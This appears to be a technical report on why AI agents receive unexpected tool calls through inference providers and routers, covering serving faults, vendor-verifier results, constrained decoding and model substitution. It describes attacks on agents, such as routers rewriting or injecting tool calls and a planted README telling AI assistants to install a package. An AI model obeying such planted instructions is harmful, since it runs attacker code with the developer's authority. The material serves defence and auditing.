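# Unexpected Tool Calls from Untrusted AI Inference Providers and Routers

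## Tool calls and the parties between a model and an agent

A large language model only produces text. Developers build an agent around it so that it can do tasks such as repairing software or updating a customer's record. The agent is a program that sends the model a task, runs the actions the model requests, and returns the results to the model. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool (a function the developer has made available) and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In most cases the agent runs the tool, with whatever permissions its user has granted.

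The agent and the model usually run on different computers. The company or server that runs the model is called the host, or inference provider, and the network address to which the agent sends its requests is called the endpoint. Many agents reach the host through a router, an intermediary that forwards their requests. A tool call may therefore pass through the software of two or more organisations before the agent runs it, and any of those organisations can alter it, by accident or on purpose.

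Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing build". The build, which turns source code into a working program, fails because a library is missing, and the agent receives a call to run `npm install lodash`, which uses npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages, to install a common library called lodash. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, points out that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's own machine, so a call runs with the developer's authority. Installing a package brings outside code onto that machine, and changing one word of the call can bring in different code.

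### One tool call from end to end

The agent's request contains the conversation so far and a list of tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, each definition has a name, a description and a schema. The schema declares the names and types of the tool's arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. In the example, the tool might be `run`, with one string argument, `command`. The request can also restrict the model's tool calls with the `tool_choice` setting. "auto" lets the model choose whether to call a tool, "required" means it must make at least one call, and "none" prevents calls.

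The schema for `run` is a weak check. It can reject a call whose command is missing or is a number, but every shell command is a string, so a command that installs the wrong package still passes.

A model continues a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text, so it cannot read a list of messages directly. A chat template, code that normally runs on the host, turns the messages and tool definitions into the exact text that the model reads, with special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI writes tool definitions in a syntax its models were trained on and inserts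 them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation.

The model then emits tokens, and its tool call is at first only text. The syntax depends on the model family. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a Hermes model writes a JSON object between an opening and a closing tag. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, Gemma 4 writes the word "call", the function's name and then the arguments in braces. Other models write something close to a line of Python.

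A parser on the host has to find that text and convert it into a structured call. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a widely used open-source program that serves models, lists more than twenty parsers, and whoever starts the server picks one. According to the manual, whether the arguments are guaranteed to fit the schema depends on the settings. If the request requires a call or names the tool, vLLM constrains generation so that the arguments fit. Under "auto", the model writes freely, the parser extracts what it can, and the arguments may be malformed. OpenAI offers a `strict` option that enforces the schema even under "auto". vLLM accepts this option for compatibility but ignores it, so a developer who moves an agent from OpenAI to vLLM loses the guarantee under "auto" without seeing an error.

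The agent receives a response with a field for ordinary text, usually named `content`, and a separate field for tool calls. Each call has an identifier, the tool's name, and the arguments as a JSON string. The response also includes a finish reason, which is "tool_calls" if the model called a tool, "stop" if it came to a natural end, or "length" if it hit the token limit. Many agents request the response as a stream. The arguments then arrive in fragments, which the agent must join before it can inspect the complete command.

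OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for this response format, warns that a model may produce invalid JSON or invent parameters that aren't in the schema, and tells developers to validate the arguments before running anything. The agent then runs the command and sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the command's output, labelled with the call's identifier. In Anthropic's version, the loop repeats while the stop reason (its name for the finish reason) is "tool_use". A wrong value in that field can end the loop while a call is still waiting. Because each round resends the conversation, every party on the path handles all of it each time.

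### Text that looks like a tool call

When the parser is missing or does not fit the model, the call arrives as tool-shaped text, which is ordinary output that looks like a tool call but is not in the structured field for tool calls. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents built with LiveKit's tools that read such text aloud to the customer. The model had picked a tool and written usable arguments, but the agent checked only the structured field for calls and treated everything else as speech. According to Wilson, the same model can score 100% on tool calling behind one endpoint and 0% behind another.

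Other agents do run calls that they find in text. By default, the agent described in gptme's *Tool Formats* has the model write a fenced code block (text set off by lines of backticks) and executes it. In its XML mode, the agent looks for calls inside tags and silently ignores fenced blocks. The same reply with `npm install lodash` in a fenced block can therefore install a package in the default mode and do nothing in XML mode. Roo Code (2025), a coding agent, switched its default that December from XML calls in text to the structured field for models that support it, and kept XML as an option.

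Anthropic advises against extracting decisions from free text. This matters for security because if an agent takes tool calls from prose, anyone who can alter the prose can add a call, and a filter that inspects only the structured field will miss it. An auditor who finds text that looks like a tool call in a log needs to know whether the agent takes calls from prose before concluding that the text was harmless.

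### What a router does, and why encryption does not stop it

A router checks the caller's credential, picks an account with a host, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response as it streams back, and records usage for billing. Many routers spread the load over several accounts and switch to another when one fails. Writers also call routers gateways, relays, proxies or aggregators.

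Developers have ordinary reasons to use a router. OpenRouter, a commercial router, says on its *Developer Platform* page that it offers more than 700 models from over 100 providers through one endpoint and one key, with automatic fallback when a provider fails. An existing program needs only a new address and key to use it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, add lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in the user's region. Organisations can also run a router themselves. New API, an open-source template for doing so, has had 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, found that 23 of 25 popular interactive agents and front ends accept a user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. They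 drew the list from OpenRouter's most-used applications, which probably tilts it towards software that works with routers.

Honest routers also change traffic, so a response that differs from what the host sent does not prove that the router is malicious. According to OpenRouter's *API Reference*, OpenRouter converts tool definitions into the form each host expects, or into a text template if the host has no interface for them. It also drops parameters that the chosen model does not support and maps finish reasons to a common set of five, keeping the original in a second field. LiteLLM, a gateway program, treats finish reasons in much the same way.

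Transport-layer security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" web addresses, does not protect a tool call from a router, though developers may assume that it protects the call in transit. TLS protects a connection between two machines, and a router splits the path into two connections, one from the agent to the router and another from the router to the host. The router decrypts the traffic from one connection and encrypts it again for the other. In between, it has the prompt, the tool definitions, the credentials in the traffic and every tool call in plain text. It does not need to break a cipher or forge a certificate, because the user made it an endpoint of the connection. In the example, the router can read the command `npm install lodash` and send the agent a different one.

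Luo and colleagues formalize the weakness. Let a response be *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the part the agent executes, and let auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1 mean that model *S* produced *c*. On a direct connection, the agent can assume auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1 because there is no intermediary. When there is a router, the agent still executes *c* without evaluating auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*), so it would also execute any substitute *c*′ that fits the schema. Encrypting the whole message from agent to host would prevent this substitution, but it would also hide the fields the router needs. The assumption about direct connections also requires an honest host, because TLS identifies the server but not the model it runs.

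### When a tool call is unexpected

Let *q* be a request, including its messages, tools and settings, and let *M* be the claimed model, which is the model, version and settings that the endpoint's operator says it serves. A tool call is unexpected if it breaks a rule that *q* sets or if *M* would seldom return it in answer to *q*. A call breaks a rule if it names an undeclared tool, if its arguments fail the schema, or if the request disabled tools. A call that installs an obscure package to fix a build that lacks lodash breaks no rule, so whether it is unexpected depends on how often *M* makes calls like it. To measure that, a tester needs a reference endpoint, which is a source of the claimed model that the tester trusts, such as the developer's own service or a local copy.

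Models normally choose each token at random, using probabilities they compute, so the same request can produce different calls. Suppose the claimed model, served perfectly, installs an unneeded package in 2% of attempts at the failing build. Over 50 attempts, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. One such call would surprise the developer who gets it but provide almost no evidence about the endpoint. If the endpoint returned 20 of them in 100 attempts, chance would not be a plausible explanation. That would be divergence, a difference between an endpoint's outputs and those of the claimed model that chance does not explain. Showing divergence takes many outputs, unless a call breaks a rule that the claimed model's own service enforces.

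A router that ignores a request's settings may not do so consistently. Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers and found that four returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, none did.

A call can be harmful without being unexpected. If a router replaces one plausible package with another, the claimed model might well have made the resulting call.

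### The possible causes

The same installation command could reach the agent in any of these ways.

| Cause | What happens | Did the claimed model produce the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The claimed model, correctly served, returns one of its rarer outputs | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Text in a file, web page or tool result acts on the model as an instruction | Yes |
| Serving fault | An unintended error in prompt formatting, decoding or parsing changes the output | In part: the prompt or the output was garbled |
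| Model substitution | The endpoint answers with a model other than the claimed one | No |
| Tampering | A party between the agent and the model changes the request or the response | Only if the change was to the request |
| Hostile host | Whoever controls the server that runs the model returns a call of their choosing | The agent cannot tell |

People confuse prompt injection with tampering because both can end with an attacker's package on the developer's machine. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that the model will read, so that the model itself returns a call its user never wanted. For example, a README file in the broken project might tell AI assistants to install a certain package, and the model might return a call to install it. Tampering with a response happens after the model has finished, as when the model returned lodash and the router sent on something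 else. Training a model to resist planted instructions therefore doesn't prevent it. A router can also add instructions to the request, which then affect the model just as a planted README would. This is still tampering, since a party on the path made the change. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found 9 of 428 routers injecting malicious code.

Some of the other distinctions depend on what the user agreed to. Switching to a fallback model is part of the service if the user has accepted it, and substitution otherwise. Format conversions that a router documents are likewise not tampering, though a mistake in one is a serving fault. An outsider may also tamper with calls by compromising an honest operator's router software. The agent receives the same altered call whether the operator or an outsider changed it, and only the remedy differs.

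The hostile host is a separate case because many defences leave it out. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest, and Luo and colleagues exclude providers that control the model's weights. A hostile host runs the chat template, the model and the parser, so it does not need to alter anything in transit. It can write the installation command itself and send it to the agent even if every later party behaves correctly.

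## Different tool calls from the same model on different hosts

Two honest hosts can run the same model and return different tool calls. The differences are easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that any company can run them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. If a test flagged every host whose calls differ from the developer's, many of the flagged companies would only have misconfigured a program. Test designers therefore need to know how much tool calls vary among honest hosts.

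Li and colleagues argue that customers need more than a model's name to know what they are getting. They describe a hosted model by its variant, host, supported request formats, maximum text length, price, speed, reliability, and the time of measurement. Price was a poor guide to the rest, because most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's price while speed, maximum length and supported formats varied widely. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 offered a given model in OpenAI's request format and 3.6 offered it in Anthropic's. The team runs a routing service, AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, but other groups have also found large differences.

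### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after users complained about tool calls from its open-weight model Kimi K2. The verifier is a public test of the companies that host K2. It sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

Half of the requests, 2,000 in all, are public, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test in an evaluation toolkit, uses them. In many, it is unclear whether the model should call a tool. In one, a user drifts from discussing phone wallpaper to spiritual enlightenment, and Moonshot's service answered without calling either of the two web tools available.

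The test's first measure covers only whether the model called a tool. Let TP be the number of requests for which both the host and the official service returned a call, FP the number for which only the host did, and FN the number for which only the official service did. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

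The formula excludes requests for which neither returned a call. It also excludes the tool's name and arguments, so calling the wrong tool at the right moment would not lower a host's score. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of responses with tool calls whose calls fit the declared schema.

Moonshot tested two versions of the model on 15 November 2025: K2-0905, released that September, and K2 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows some of the results. Moonshot published exact *F*<sub>1</sub> scores only for hosts below its threshold.

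| Model | Endpoint | Agreement on when to call (*F*<sub>1</sub>) | Responses with tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-0905 | Moonshot (official) | about 84% with itself | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| K2-0905 | Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
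| K2-0905 | Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot (official) | about 76% with itself | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | at least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | at least 73% | 1,893 | 84.63% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 72.22% | 1,778 | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |

Moonshot also ran its own service several times to measure its consistency. The average *F*<sub>1</sub> was 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, with lowest scores of 82.71% and 75.81%. If two runs return the same number of calls, these averages mean that the runs disagree on whether to call a tool in about one request in ten for K2-0905 and nearly one in four for K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore set its thresholds a little below the averages, at 80% and 73%, and most hosts passed.

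The failures differed by host. Chutes returned tool calls for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests. Its *F*<sub>1</sub> implies that it made nearly every call that the official service made and about 1,700 more. Nebius called tools about half as often as the official service, so its *F*<sub>1</sub> could not have exceeded 67% even if every call had matched. All of Groq's calls fit the schema, but its *F*<sub>1</sub> implies that about 240 of its 1,042 calls were for requests where the official service made none. NovitaAI missed the threshold by less than a point, which is weak evidence of a fault.

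The K2 Thinking threshold is less strict than it looks. The official service calls a tool in about half of the requests, so an endpoint that called one in every request would score 66%, only seven points below the threshold. Auditors using this test should check the number of calls as well as the score.

Schema accuracy varied even among hosts that closely matched Moonshot on when to call a tool. For K2-0905, five hosts and Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service scored 100%, while six other endpoints, including Together and Baseten, scored between 71% and 77%. A host's accuracy can also differ between models. DeepInfra scored 100% with K2-0905 but 87% with K2 Thinking.

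Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells the service that defines a perfect score. Moonshot AI's newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluation as confirming that the company's own service gives a major boost to tool calling. Because the requests are public, others can check at least part of the comparison.

In 2026, Moonshot AI released a successor to this test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model. According to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The verifier therefore first checks that an endpoint enforces the right settings, and a host must pass this check before the other tests start. It keeps the tool-call comparison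 and adds two image-input tests, a mathematics test with very long answers, and a coding test that Moonshot has not released. The long answers can expose errors in cached data, or damage from quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory), that shorter tests miss.

A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will repeat it often. In the announcement, Moonshot lists scores for its own service, such as 98.4 on the mathematics test, and promises a public leaderboard of hosts. It now also gives makers of serving software early access to its models so that they can find faults before customers do.

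### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

One of the endpoints with low schema accuracy was vLLM, the open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of the K2 Vendor Verifier on K2-0905 with vLLM version 0.11.0. Moonshot's own service had returned 1,286 valid tool calls in one run and 1,301 in another, with no schema errors. vLLM returned 218, less than a fifth as many, although it used the published weights and nobody had tampered with anything.

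The largest loss came from a missing marker at the end of the prompt. A chat template normally ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model begins a reply. Kimi's template added this marker only when the serving program passed the parameter `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the parameters that a template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for undeclared parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer located the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the parameter explicitly.

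The next fault occurred when a model called a tool without writing any text. vLLM converted the assistant message's empty text into a list containing one empty text item, a form it uses internally for all messages. Kimi's template expected plain text and printed the list literally, so the string `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` appeared in the model's prompt just before its own earlier tool call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

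The last fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi labels each call with the tool's name and a running number, as in `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes produced `search:2` instead. The parser looked for the name after the full stop, so it discarded calls with the short label even though their names and arguments were usable. The model tended to produce the short form when earlier calls in the conversation had labels from another system. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting all old labels before passing the conversation to the model, but other hosts had no way of knowing about this step until Moonshot told them. A router that moves a conversation from one host to another could leave it with labels from more than one system.

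Two of the three faults appear only in conversations that already contain tool calls, so a tester who sends a one-message request would miss both.

After the fixes, vLLM's *F*<sub>1</sub> rose to 83.57%, as close to Moonshot's service as repeated runs of that service are to each other. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 in the final results table, though the accompanying text gives 971. Schema accuracy fell from 88% (218 of 248 calls) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325). The earlier figure was inflated because it excluded calls that vLLM failed to recognise. A host's schema accuracy can therefore fall even as its service improves.

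Many of the remaining errors were more alarming. The model sometimes called tools that the request had not declared, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. For example, a developer might let a coding agent run commands while it repairs a build, then withdraw the `run` tool and ask for a written summary. The model might still call `run`, and if the agent looks up tools by name without checking the current list, it will execute the command. This would look like an intrusion in a log, but an honest host with the right weights can produce it.

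### Tool calls that arrive as text or as errors

Parsers also fail in ways that users can see. Many model families mark their tool calls with special tokens or tags, and if these markers reach the user, the host failed to convert the call. A user of NVIDIA's hosted DeepSeek 3.2 reported in *Native tool calls fail on DeepSeek 3.2* that a question about the weather in London produced a call in the body of the reply and nothing in the structured field. Another user suggested that a parser setting was missing, and the fault later disappeared.

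On other hosts, the markers appear inside error messages. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on the host Groq's forum, a user posted an error that included the model's failed output. The output contained two opening markers instead of one, the Spanish word "función", and a tool called `check_check_availability`. Another user with the same problem said that the system prompt was not in Spanish and that more than 90% of requests worked. A Groq employee replied that the company had made its parser more aggressive at detecting failed calls, so that the agent would get an error and could try again. This is safer than passing the text through, but a retry draws a new sample from the model, so the second call may differ from the failed one.

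Tool calls can also get lost when a model writes out its reasoning. Wilson points out that the host then needs one parser to separate the reasoning from the answer and another to extract the call. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (June 2026) reports results for seven open models on Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models across many machines. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 probes. NVIDIA attributed three of these failures to timeouts and 18 to parsing or the form of the response, with raw call syntax often appearing in the reasoning. In a newer development version of Dynamo, the same model failed two of 36, both because of its own behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed none of its 46 probes in either version.

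The snapshot also records a less visible fault, where the call arrives in the right field but an argument is damaged. In some probes, the requested string contained text resembling one of the model's markers. With Gemma 4, the parser returned a structured call whose SQL string (a database command) stopped before that text. The call can still fit the schema because the shortened argument is still a string. If a command to delete certain rows lost the clause specifying which rows, it would delete every row in the table. An agent cannot tell from the call alone whether the string was truncated this way or deliberately edited.

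These faults can occur even when a model's developer works closely with the makers of the serving software. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, replaced the usual template with a program that builds the prompt token by token, and vLLM supported the new format on the day of release. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) nevertheless warns that K3 occasionally writes calls in a form its own parser doesn't handle. The structured field then comes back empty, even though simple test requests on the same server parse correctly. vLLM advises developers to test on their own traffic and to retry or fall back when the field is empty. Wilson's quick test, which sends one request with a tool attached and checks where the call appears in the response, would catch a missing parser but would probably miss an intermittent fault like this one.

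A failed request can also look like a model that did not call a tool. Li and colleagues found hosts that returned the status code for success when a request failed, with either an empty body or an error message. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traced one such case to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama rejected every request that included tools for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because a setting in their templates marked them as lacking tool support. The test program saved the rejection as the model's reply, so anyone analysing the log would have given both models a score of 0%, although neither had run.

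Tang and Zheng then sent the same kind of request to other serving programs. llama.cpp ran the model files that Ollama had rejected. With its default settings, vLLM rejected requests with tools regardless of the model, while SGLang accepted them but returned the call as text. Describing the tools in the prompt as well as in the structured tool list raised one small Qwen model's average share of valid calls from 23% to 82%. Replacing the structured list with text lowered Llama-3.2's share from 60% to 44%. The experiment used eight runs per model, too few to rank the models, but the rejections occurred every time.

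### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents many of these errors by restricting what the model can write. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid tool call and gives all others a probability of zero. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the software samples from

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u*∈*A*</sub> *p*(*u*) for *t* in *A*, and *p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise.

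The allowed set comes from the request's tool names and schemas. Once a call has started, for instance, the software can allow only the declared names. Moonshot calls its version the Enforcer, and the engineer who debugged vLLM says it is why Moonshot's service never calls undeclared tools. The lack of such a constraint probably also explains much of the gap in Moonshot's table between hosts with perfect schema accuracy and those near 75%, since Moonshot advises hosts to add one.

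The technique has since spread. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), from the developers of a widely used constraint library, reports 100% schema accuracy with almost no loss of speed. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* says that the host had maintained its own modified copy of vLLM to reach 100% with Kimi and DeepSeek models. Version 0.31 of vLLM made the copy unnecessary, at least for the newer models, if the host switches the constraint on. According to its current manual, vLLM also supports the `strict` option under "auto", where earlier versions ignored it. The constraint applies if at least one tool sets the option and the parser supports it, unless the host has switched it off. Two hosts with the same version of vLLM and the same weights can therefore behave differently.

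A valid tool call may still be a bad one. vLLM guarantees a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one", according to its manual. Suppose each tool name is a single token, and the model assigns a 60% probability to an image generator that is no longer available, 30% to `search` and 10% to `run`. Constrained decoding removes the image generator and rescales the rest, raising `search` to 75% and `run` to 25%. Every call now names a declared tool. The underlying error remains, but checking names and schemas can no longer detect it.

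Forcing the model to make a call on every turn also removes its ability to stop. In a single-step test by Tang and Zheng, each of the nine local models produced a valid call in all eight trials. When the researchers applied the same constraint throughout a task, the weaker models kept calling tools for 600 to 900 turns, and one had reached 869 when they cut it off. This is a reason not to require a call on every turn. Under "auto", the constraint can apply only after the model has begun a call, so the model can still stop.

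The constraint can also conflict with the model's own format. A Hugging Face user reported in *tool_choice* that when a request required a tool call, GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0 produced special tokens that the constraint did not allow. The agent would see little sign of a formatting problem, because some requests ended in a server error and others, with four tools and no limit on length, hung until the client stopped waiting.

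Constrained decoding is another legitimate reason for endpoints to return different tool calls. It changes the output probabilities, so a host that uses it will return a different mix of calls from one that does not, even if both run the claimed model's exact weights. The reference endpoint therefore needs the same constraint, or the comparison has to allow for its effect.

### Routing by tool-call error rate

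A router that handles traffic for many hosts can compare them on real requests. OpenRouter began doing this in August 2025, checking every tool call for valid JSON, a declared tool name and arguments that fit the schema. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that hosts of the same model differed far more in how often and how accurately they called tools than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter gave large customers less weight and compared hosts within single applications to reduce the effect of differences between customers. In October 2025 it introduced Exacto, a hand-picked set of more reliable hosts for five models.

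Auto Exacto replaced the fixed lists in March 2026 and runs by default on requests with tools. It recomputes its scores about every five minutes from speed, tool-call errors and two benchmarks (Oliva 2026, *Auto Exacto*). It ranks hosts that do unusually badly for a given model last, and puts hosts with too little data in the middle. Within each group, OpenRouter keeps its usual order, based on price and speed.

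Oliva reports that error rates fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to nearer 1%. The rate fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and by 16% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's score on an airline customer-service benchmark rose from 69% to 74%.

OpenRouter has an interest in these results because it sells the routing they support. The results also come from about two days of traffic before and after a change. OpenRouter did not randomly split requests between the old and new methods, so customers may have sent somewhat different requests in the two periods. Still, a fall from 8% to 1% is hard to explain by that difference alone, and it suggests that a few badly performing hosts had caused most of the GLM errors.

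The error rate also misses tool calls that arrive as text. OpenRouter's documentation defines it as the share of requests ending in tool calls for which at least one call was invalid, and replies with the call in the text are recorded separately. A host with no working parser could therefore have a low error rate, since the few calls it did return might all be valid. The airline benchmark should expose such a host, because the model can't complete the benchmark's tasks without tools. OpenRouter lowers a host's priority when its benchmark score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline, which is the median score of all hosts of that model over roughly the first three weeks of testing. If most hosts shared a fault in those weeks, the baseline would reflect it.

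Honest hosts also differ most in those early weeks. Clark cites tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, in which the hosts of gpt-oss-120b had widely different scores six days after its release and similar ones by the following month. A gap in the first week is therefore weaker grounds for suspicion than the same gap three months later. OpenRouter's automatic routing may send successive requests to different hosts, so testers need to specify the host in each request, as OpenRouter does in its own benchmarks.

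Oliva blames parsers for most of the variation and has seen no measurable harm to tool calls from quantization alone. Moonshot traced many odd benchmark scores to decoding settings, and the main cause in the vLLM case was the prompt. All of these are serving faults. Clark writes that OpenRouter does not believe any of its hosts has ever intentionally compromised a model's quality. But OpenRouter depends on those hosts for its business, and its error rates could not settle the question, because a cheaper model behind constrained decoding would also return calls that fit the schema.

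## Another model behind the same name

Two endpoints can also return different tool calls because they run different models. Model substitution means answering a request with a model other than the claimed one. The obvious motive is saving money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but runs the 70-billion-parameter version, which needs far less memory. The paper also describes a non-fraudulent motive: a busy host may send requests to a variant with spare capacity.

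Let *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the advertised model answers prompt *x* with output *y*, and let *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the same probability for the provider's endpoint. Cai and colleagues define the provider as honest if the two are equal for every prompt that users might send. Otherwise, substitution has occurred.

This definition suits statistical tests but is too broad. Constrained decoding and a broken chat template both change an endpoint's output probabilities without replacing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposal for a substitution test, raises a similar objection to audits that compare an endpoint with only one deployment of the claimed model. An auditor needs to know whether different weights produced the output and whether the operator had told the user this could happen.

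### Which changes break the promise

| Case | Does another model answer? | Does it break the promise to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | A compressed copy of the claimed model does | Yes, unless the host discloses the precision |
| Announced fallback | Yes | No, if the agreed conditions for it hold |
| Name that moves to a newer version | Yes, from the day of the change | No for a name documented as the current version, yes for a dated one |
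| Hidden system prompt | No | Yes, unless the operator discloses it |
| Cheaper model for some requests | Yes, for those requests | Yes |

Cai and colleagues count a quantized copy of a model as a substitute. Users would have trouble noticing one, since classifiers the team trained to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit copies were only 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. A host that publishes the precision it uses has still kept its promise, because customers can decide whether to accept it.

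Whether a fallback is legitimate can depend on what happened just before it. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, imagine a customer who has agreed that requests start on route A, a particular host and model, and move to route B only after a failure such as a timeout. The router keeps the agreement if it uses B after A times out, but breaks it if it uses B without trying A. The customer receives the same response either way, so only a trustworthy record of the route can show which happened.

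A model name without a date often refers to whichever version is current, so tool calls can change overnight without any breach. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers with approved access to its security models that "Alias resolution can change". A dated name is supposed to refer to one fixed version, so serving a newer model under that name is a substitution even if the newer model is better. Labels can also be inconsistent. One router in the study by Wu and colleagues returned a dated name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and an undated name in the rest.

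A hidden system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the claim covers settings as well as the model, and the customer may pay for the extra text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compared token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% deviated from the model's official chat template, in some cases because of a hidden prompt. Wu and colleagues sent one question that OpenAI's service counted as 36 input tokens. Three routers reported more than 4,400, and at least one charged for the surplus. Either a long hidden prompt or false accounting would explain these figures.

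Using a cheaper model for only some requests saves less money but is harder to detect. Even a small share of substituted requests can affect most agent tasks, because one task takes many requests. If a router sends a random 10% of requests to the cheaper model, a task with 30 requests has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of getting at least one answer from it, and later steps build on that answer. A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 also reached a larger share of users than of requests. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some Sonnet 4 requests went to wrongly configured servers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

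One router that Wu and colleagues tested may have been sending some requests for "GPT-6 Astra" to an older model. When asked the same question about Super Bowl LX, the router's "GPT-6 Astra" sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the game had not yet taken place.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

Much of the evidence for substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developer does not offer it, use the reseller's own credentials, and do not document where requests go. OpenRouter falls outside this definition because it discloses its routing.

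The team began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a hosted language model, 21 sent requests to a shadow API. The team searched GitHub for the addresses of those APIs, which led to more papers and services, and repeated the search until it found no new ones. In total, it found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

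Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. They chose popular, public services that all offered the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main identity check was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official service's.

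| Claimed model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as claimed | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as claimed |
| GPT-5-mini | as claimed | as claimed | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as claimed |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
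| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as claimed | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as claimed | DeepSeek-Chat |

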